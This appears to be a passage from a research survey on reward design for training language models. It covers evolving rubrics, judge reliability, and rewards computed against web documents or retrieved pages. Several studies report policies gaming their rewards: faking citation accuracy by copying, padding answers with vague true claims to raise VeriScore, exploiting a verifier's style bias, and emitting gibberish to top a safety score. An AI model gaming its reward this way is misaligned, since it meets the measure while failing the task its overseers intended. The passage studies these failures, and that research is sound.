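Writing criteria in advance to penalise likely mistakes may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a policy's most important mistakes are hard to predict with a language model. Other researchers therefore revise the rubric once the mistakes appear.

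Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, did this for an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports. Each question starts with a fixed set of criteria, most of them based on search results. At every step, a language model reads the latest rollouts and writes new criteria, some to reward useful information the policy has found and others to discourage bad habits. For example, if the policy copies passages word for word to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise that.

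The program limits the number of added criteria by keeping those whose scores vary most between rollouts. This removes criteria that every response meets, but it may also favour unreliable ones. If the judge marks a criterion "met" or "not met" at random with equal probability, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for a reliable criterion that one in eight responses meets.

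Without the evolving criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. Fixed rubrics based on search results raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 54.7 to 56.7 after 500 steps. Fixed rubrics written without a search raised it to 55.6, and one general rubric raised it to 54.8. When Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu was built, wrote and judged the evolving criteria, the gain was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT models did so.

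Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, test whether judges give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 rollouts and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a given criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the rate of credit by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did.

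The proposed remedy scores each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether it supports that content. The lowest of the three scores counts. Between stages of training, a language model may also reword an unclear criterion. The program accepts the new wording only if it brings the verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement is the same. The method also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails.

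MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of test questions about medical research. Its advantage was much smaller against other training algorithms that Fan and Yoon tested. With Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric scored 76.8%, GRPO 70.0% and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, 76.6%. They ran each configuration only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

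Training on the final rubric from the start did not reproduce the gains. On the hard part of HealthBench, the full method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 8.83 to 13.02. The final rubric alone raised it only to 9.04, less than the 10.56 from ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria suited to the policy's late mistakes are less useful early in training. If they are right, the benefit comes from changing the rubric along with the policy, so a developer could not get it by reusing the finished rubric.

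### What happens when the reference is false

None of these studies varied the accuracy of the reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written with and without a reference, and acknowledge that the reference's quality affects the rubric. Li and colleagues checked that each reference was faithful to its source document, but a faithful answer can repeat the document's errors. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the verifier.

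*C2* (2026) comes closer. It varied the share of poor rubrics from 10% to 90% in a test on 300 examples. Poor rubrics could make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Letting the judge reject rubrics that seemed misleading helped more as poor rubrics became more common, though a weaker judge sometimes rejected useful ones. The test covered judging but not training, and a poor rubric is not necessarily false.

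Changing the rubrics during training would not necessarily remove a false claim from them. MetaRubric's review protects the meaning of the original criteria, so a revision can clarify a criterion that requires 150 mEq but should not change the dose. Shao and colleagues' method could add a criterion for the right dose after a search, but it keeps the initial criteria throughout training. About 4,000 of DR Tulu's training prompts came from Gunjal and colleagues' data, with the original rubrics as the initial criteria.

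## Web documents as reference texts

Reference answers take effort to write, but the web holds a huge amount of text that can serve as a reference. In ordinary pre-training, the model reads the beginning of a document and learns to make the actual next token more likely, so each document provides the reference for its own continuation. Since 2025, several research groups have tried replacing some of this imitation with reinforcement learning. The policy writes its own continuation and gets a reward that depends on the document, more strictly in some methods than in others.

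Web documents can be false, badly written or both. Suppose a page reads "Spiders are not insects. A spider has six legs", and the policy has to continue from "A spider has". The table gives the reward for four continuations under an exact-match rule, a same-meaning rule and a factuality judge. The judge's reward depends on whether it relies on the page or its own knowledge.

| Continuation | Exact match | Same meaning | Judge trusts the page | Judge trusts its own knowledge |
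|---|---|---|---|---|
| "six legs" (false) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "three pairs of legs" (false) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "eight legs" (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "no wings" (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Exact match with the next text

Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest rule. The policy reasons about the text so far, then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the beginning of the real continuation byte for byte and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. In the spider example, "six" and "six legs" both get 1, while "6" gets 0 because the page spells the number out.

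Dong and colleagues use GRPO with eight rollouts and no KL penalty. If the reference text wrongly says "six", and one rollout predicts "six" while the other seven correctly predict "eight", the false prediction gets an advantage of +2.65 and each true one gets −0.38. If all eight predict "eight", there is no update. The same happens when no rollout matches a wrong answer key.

They also tried partial credit, where a wrong prediction scored the probability the model assigned to it. This worked about as well as the exact-match rule, but it would not protect the policy from the false page. Even if "Eight" scored 0.9 instead of 0, GRPO's normalisation would leave the advantages unchanged.

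The choice of training positions might offer some protection. Dong and colleagues kept only the positions where a small model was unsure of the next token, measured by entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more options. If the small model gives "eight" 95% and "six" 5%, the entropy is about 0.2 nats. If it gives four years equal probability for a date in a little-known biography, the entropy is 1.39 nats. A cut-off of 0.5, the lowest they used for their test sets, would skip the spider error but keep a wrong date in the biography. So the filter could remove errors about familiar facts and keep those a model is least able to recognise.

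The experiments don't test this, because the training text was 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, not ordinary web pages. After training, a 14-billion-parameter policy correctly predicted 45.1% of tokens in the easiest test set, compared with 41.6% for the starting policy when it predicted without reasoning. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. Dong and colleagues argue that a rule based on correct predictions minimises reward hacking. An exact match is hard to fake, but the rule would still reward a policy for correctly predicting the text of a false document.

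### A judge that compares meanings

In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) have the policy predict the next sentence. A judge gives 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real continuation and 0 if it does not. At first they required a match with the next sentence alone, which was too strict because the policy often wrote predictions that also covered the sentences after it. They got better results in mathematics when they showed the judge several sentences of the continuation and accepted any prediction that matched their beginning.

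This rule removes much of the style noise and keeps the accuracy noise. "Three pairs of legs" gets the same reward as "six legs", but the correct answer, "eight legs", still gets none. The judge's only instruction is to check whether the answer agrees with the reference, so even a judge that could give the right number itself should reject "eight legs".

In a second task, the policy fills in a missing sentence and can also see the sentence after it. If that next sentence is "That is as many as an ant has", the policy can work out that the missing number is six, and it earns a reward for reconstructing the writer's mistake.

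Both methods have the policy predict the most probable continuation, so it might learn that a careless page will probably contain "six" and still correctly answer "eight" when a user asks. It might also learn to make the error itself. Neither study measured which happens.

Li and colleagues rely on filtering to keep poor documents out. They collected text from sources such as Wikipedia, arXiv and discussion threads, and removed near-duplicates and passages that overlapped with their tests. They then used fixed rules to discard clearly unsuitable text and a language model to assess the quality of the rest. Filters like these can catch spam and garbled pages, but a well-written page with one wrong number could easily pass.

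The method raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.7 to 64.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with the same model after basic training in following instructions. The comparison does not include a model trained on the same documents by ordinary next-token prediction, so some of the gain may come from the extra text rather than the reward.

A separate experiment at Meta has a better control. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to imitate web text with reasoning inserted by another model. They then used a similar same-meaning reward from a judge, and finished every run with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. With 7,000 steps of imitation, the model averaged 33.5% on five mathematics and science tests. Extending the imitation to 10,000 steps raised the average to 34.8%. Adding 5,000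 steps with the judge's reward instead raised it to 37.9% and used less text. Reinforcement learning needs more computation per token, so the two runs did not use equal computation, but the result suggests that the reward adds something beyond the documents.

### Choosing among several continuations

The main pre-training method in the same paper, which Tan and colleagues call self-improving pretraining, depends least on the document. They cut a document into chunks of 128 tokens and collect several candidates for the next chunk: the original continuation, a rewrite by a stronger model, and the policy's own rollouts. A judge scores the candidates, and the policy learns from the scores. Most experiments use DPO, with the highest-scoring candidate as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. Tan and colleagues chose DPO partly because it can learn from text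 the policy did not write.

The reward depends on the aim of training:

- For quality, the judge compares every pair of candidates, and a candidate's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
- For safety, the judge also decides whether each candidate is safe, and the reward combines the two verdicts.
- For factuality, a candidate gets 1 for no hallucination (invented or false content), 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one, plus its quality score.

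The policy was a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. The documents came from RedPajama, a large web corpus, and SlimPajama, a more strictly filtered version of it. For the safety experiments, Tan and colleagues selected RedPajama documents with unsafe content so that the policy could learn to continue an unsafe text safely. The table shows their main results, which all come from further training an existing model.

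| Aim and measure | Starting policy | Next-token training on the same corpus | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality: win rate against the starting policy | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality: average of several tests | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety: average of five tests | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

The paper reports relative gains of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety "over standard pretraining". Those percentages match gains of 15.3 and 14.2 points over the starting policy's scores. Compared with next-token training on the same corpus, the relative gains are about 31% and 21%.

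The win rate of 86.3% needs more caution because the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B, chose the winners in both training and testing, with the same prompt. The win rate is therefore only the proxy score measured on new text. With eight rollouts, a policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 84.3%, while one trained with a fine-tuned Llama judge reached 72.1%. Part of that gap may come from GPT-OSS-120B favouring the kind of text it rewarded during training.

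Tests without a judge show smaller gains. The average on eight standard benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 50.8 after quality training. Factuality training raised the two scores on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. The safety result is more convincing than the win rate because it used different judges for training (the fine-tuned Llama model) and testing (GPT-OSS-120B).

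### What the rewrite and the judge add

For the three main results, the candidates were 16 rollouts in the quality and factuality runs, and 16 rollouts plus the original continuation in the safety run. None of these runs used a rewrite, though Tan and colleagues tested rewrites in other safety runs. Quality in the table is the win rate against the starting policy.

| Training method | Quality, ordinary text | Quality, unsafe text | Safety |
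|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the originals | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Imitate the rewrites | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Always prefer the rewrite to one rollout | 53.6 | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| Judge: rewrite, one rollout | 60.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 |
| Judge: original, one rollout | 55.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| Judge: 16 rollouts | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |
| Judge: original, 16 rollouts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |
| Judge: original, rewrite, 16 rollouts | 72.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 |

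Rewrites are most useful when the policy only imitates them. Without a judge, replacing the originals with rewrites raised safety by 11 points but did not improve quality. Having a judge choose between a rewrite and one rollout, instead of always preferring the rewrite, raised safety, quality on ordinary text and quality on unsafe text by 4 to 7 points each. Choosing from 16 rollouts raised safety and quality on ordinary text by more, but quality on unsafe text was lower than with one rollout. Adding a rewrite to the 16 rollouts did not help.

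Results differ for a model that starts from random weights, because its own continuations are poor at first. Training such a model to imitate rewrites raised safety from 85.2 to 96.7 but left the quality win rate at 1.6%. Letting a judge choose between a rewrite and a rollout produced a similar safety score, 97.5, and raised the win rate to 32.4%. The judge mostly chose the original or the rewrite early in training and chose rollouts more often as the policy improved.

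Safety scores need to be read alongside a second measure. In one run without a judge, a policy that imitated its own single rollouts reached a safety score of 99.5, the highest in these experiments, by producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, and its quality win rate was 2.0%.

The original continuation also worked badly as the only standard of comparison. When the judge compared each of 16 rollouts only with the original, not with one another, quality on ordinary text fell from 73.6 to 59.6. Such comparisons probably do little to identify the best rollout when most rollouts beat the original or most lose to it.

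Filtering the documents had a much smaller effect on safety than judging the continuations. Next-token training gave a safety score of 77.0 on SlimPajama and 75.5 on a deliberately unsafe selection from RedPajama, while training with judged continuations on the same unsafe selection gave 91.1. Filtering removes unsafe text, so the policy is not trained to respond to it.

A rewriter could in principle correct false documents too, and its prompt includes an instruction to fix factual errors, but its training discouraged this. For a safe passage, the rewriter earned a reward only if it copied the original exactly, and it learned to reproduce about 98% of the tokens. "A spider has six legs" is false but safe, so the rewriter would probably leave it unchanged. For unsafe passages, the reward combined safety with quality, and the quality prompt mentions factual accuracy only as a secondary concern.

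Choosing a reward for a rewriter is difficult in general. *RePro* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning to rephrase web documents for pre-training. Its experiments showed that a measure that selects useful documents well may be a poor reward for rewriting them, because the rewriter can exploit it. The best measure for selecting documents was a classifier based on short word sequences. A rewriter could raise its score by using phrases that score highly, without making the document more useful.

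### A reference that the judge must assume is accurate

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that human-written documents vary in factuality, and say that a policy should not always match the human continuation, which may be false. Yet in their factuality prompt, they instruct the judge to assume that this continuation is accurate and to use it as the main reference.

The prompt softens this by also accepting general knowledge as ground truth, but it gives no instruction for when the two conflict. A statement counts as correct if either the human text or general knowledge supports it, and as a definite hallucination if it contradicts either one. In the spider example, "six legs" and "eight legs" would each count as both correct and a definite hallucination. The judges in the earlier swapped-reference tests usually followed the reference when its error was believable, so an error in the web page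 could often determine the verdict.

The added quality score might not correct this, although its prompt prefers the more factual of two coherent continuations. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts say "six" and 8 say "eight", that the quality judge always prefers "eight", and that the rollouts are otherwise equally good. The "eight" rollouts win 77% of their comparisons and the "six" rollouts 23%. If the factuality judge trusts the page, the total scores are 0.77 for "eight" and 1.23 for "six", so DPO trains the policy to prefer "six".

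How much harm this does depends on how often the human text is wrong. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues used three models to check 200 human continuations from SlimPajama without a reference. With the most comparable prompt, GPT-4o found a definite hallucination in 2% of them, GPT-OSS-120B in 21%, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in none. After checking some verdicts by hand, they considered GPT-4o the most reliable but chose GPT-OSS-120B as the judge for training.

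If GPT-4o's count is about right, at least nine in ten of GPT-OSS-120B's error flags on the human texts were mistaken. It would then make sense to tell that judge to trust the document, because the document is wrong less often than the judge. If GPT-OSS-120B's count is right, about a fifth of the references contain a clear error. The paper gives no human count to show which is correct.

GPT-OSS-120B was also stricter on model-written continuations when it saw the human continuation. It found no hallucination in 26% of them without the human text and in 12% with it. Tan and colleagues conclude from their manual checks that references improve the judgements. Some of the additional hallucinations it flagged could still be true statements that the human text contradicts or omits. The study has no training run in which the factuality judge worked without the human text, so the effect of including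 that text on the policy is unknown.

### Rewards computed against retrieved pages

Checking a response against several pages reduces dependence on any one of them. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a score of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction with retrieved web pages and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-8B this way on prompts from real chats. They collected up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages for each response, and Qwen3-32B was the verifier.

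The table compares this binary reward with VeriScore, which gives partial credit for supported claims, and with a judge's rating of overall quality. The first two columns give the share of false claims in long answers and the share of false answers to short questions. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of chat responses.

| Reward | False claims, long answers | False answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
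|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradiction with the pages | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors the most and hardly affected chat quality. Training on VeriScore lowered chat quality by more than 12 points. Chen and colleagues found that the policy had learned to write vague, obviously true statements and irrelevant facts, which raise the share of supported claims. When the verifier rated responses from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

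A weakness of the binary reward is that a response can avoid contradictions by making few claims. With a weak KL penalty, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and a stronger penalty prevented this. In the main run, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the lost claims were false.

False pages could have a different effect here than under the pre-training rules. If one retrieved page says that spiders have six legs and another says eight, a strict verifier finds a contradiction whichever number the policy gives. Only a response that omits the number or admits to not knowing it gets the reward. Mixed evidence would then teach the policy to abstain rather than repeat the error. Long answers are especially likely to contradict a faulty page. If each of ten true claims has a 2% chance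 of doing so, the whole answer scores 0 about 18% of the time.

Chen and colleagues found the pages by searching with the response stored in the chat data, which an OpenAI model had written. If that response contained a common misconception, the search may have favoured pages that repeat it.

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) score sentences using word counts from across Wikipedia, which avoids relying on any particular page. Their program takes the first subject and object it finds in each sentence and counts how often their words occur near each other. A sentence gets −0.2 for no co-occurrences, −0.1 for one to four, 0 for five to 19, and +0.1 for 20 or more. A separate reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

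The counts are informative but noisy. When Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of at least 20. One false page hardly affects such a count. But the program ignores the relation between the subject and the object, so "A spider has six legs" could score well because many articles contrast spiders with six-legged insects.

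Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with both the counts and the reward for correct answers raised its average accuracy on five sets of factual questions from 30.3% to 37.7%. Removing either one reduced the average to about 32.5%. The reward for correct answers can partly offset a misleading count, and the counts give the policy feedback on individual sentences, which a single reward for the answer can't provide.

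No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained policies on a reward computed against retrieved pages while varying the accuracy or style of those pages. Chen and colleagues varied the form of the reward, and Fan and colleagues used the same copy of Wikipedia throughout. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval* (2026) comes close, because its policy reads search results that contain misleading passages. However, its reward comes from a fixed rule that those passages cannot corrupt. The rule gives +1 for a correct and complete answer, −1 for using a forbidden passage or skipping the search, and 0 otherwise.

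*Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) varied the quality of documents, but used them to help models answer questions rather than to compute rewards. Cleaning up documents made from speech raised their ratings from human experts and language-model judges, but did not make them more useful for answering questions. Accuracy was 23% without documents and 75% with the most refined version. Passages from the wrong subject lowered it to 10%, so relevance affected accuracy far more than cleanup did.
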